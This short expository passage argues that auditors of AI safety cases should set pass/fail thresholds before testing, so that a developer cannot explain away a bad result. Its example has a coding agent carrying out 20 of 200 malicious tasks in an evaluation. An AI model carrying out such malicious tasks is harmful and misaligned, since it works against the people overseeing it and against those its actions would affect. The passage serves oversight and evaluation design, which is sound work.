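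A safety case has no obvious point at which it fails. The developer writes it, chooses the evidence and can usually find a reassuring way to describe a bad result. An auditor can counter this by setting a threshold and decision rule for each measurable claim before the tests begin. If the coding agent then carries out 20 of the 200 malicious tasks, exceeding the threshold, the auditor records a breach, however persuasive the rest of the safety case is.
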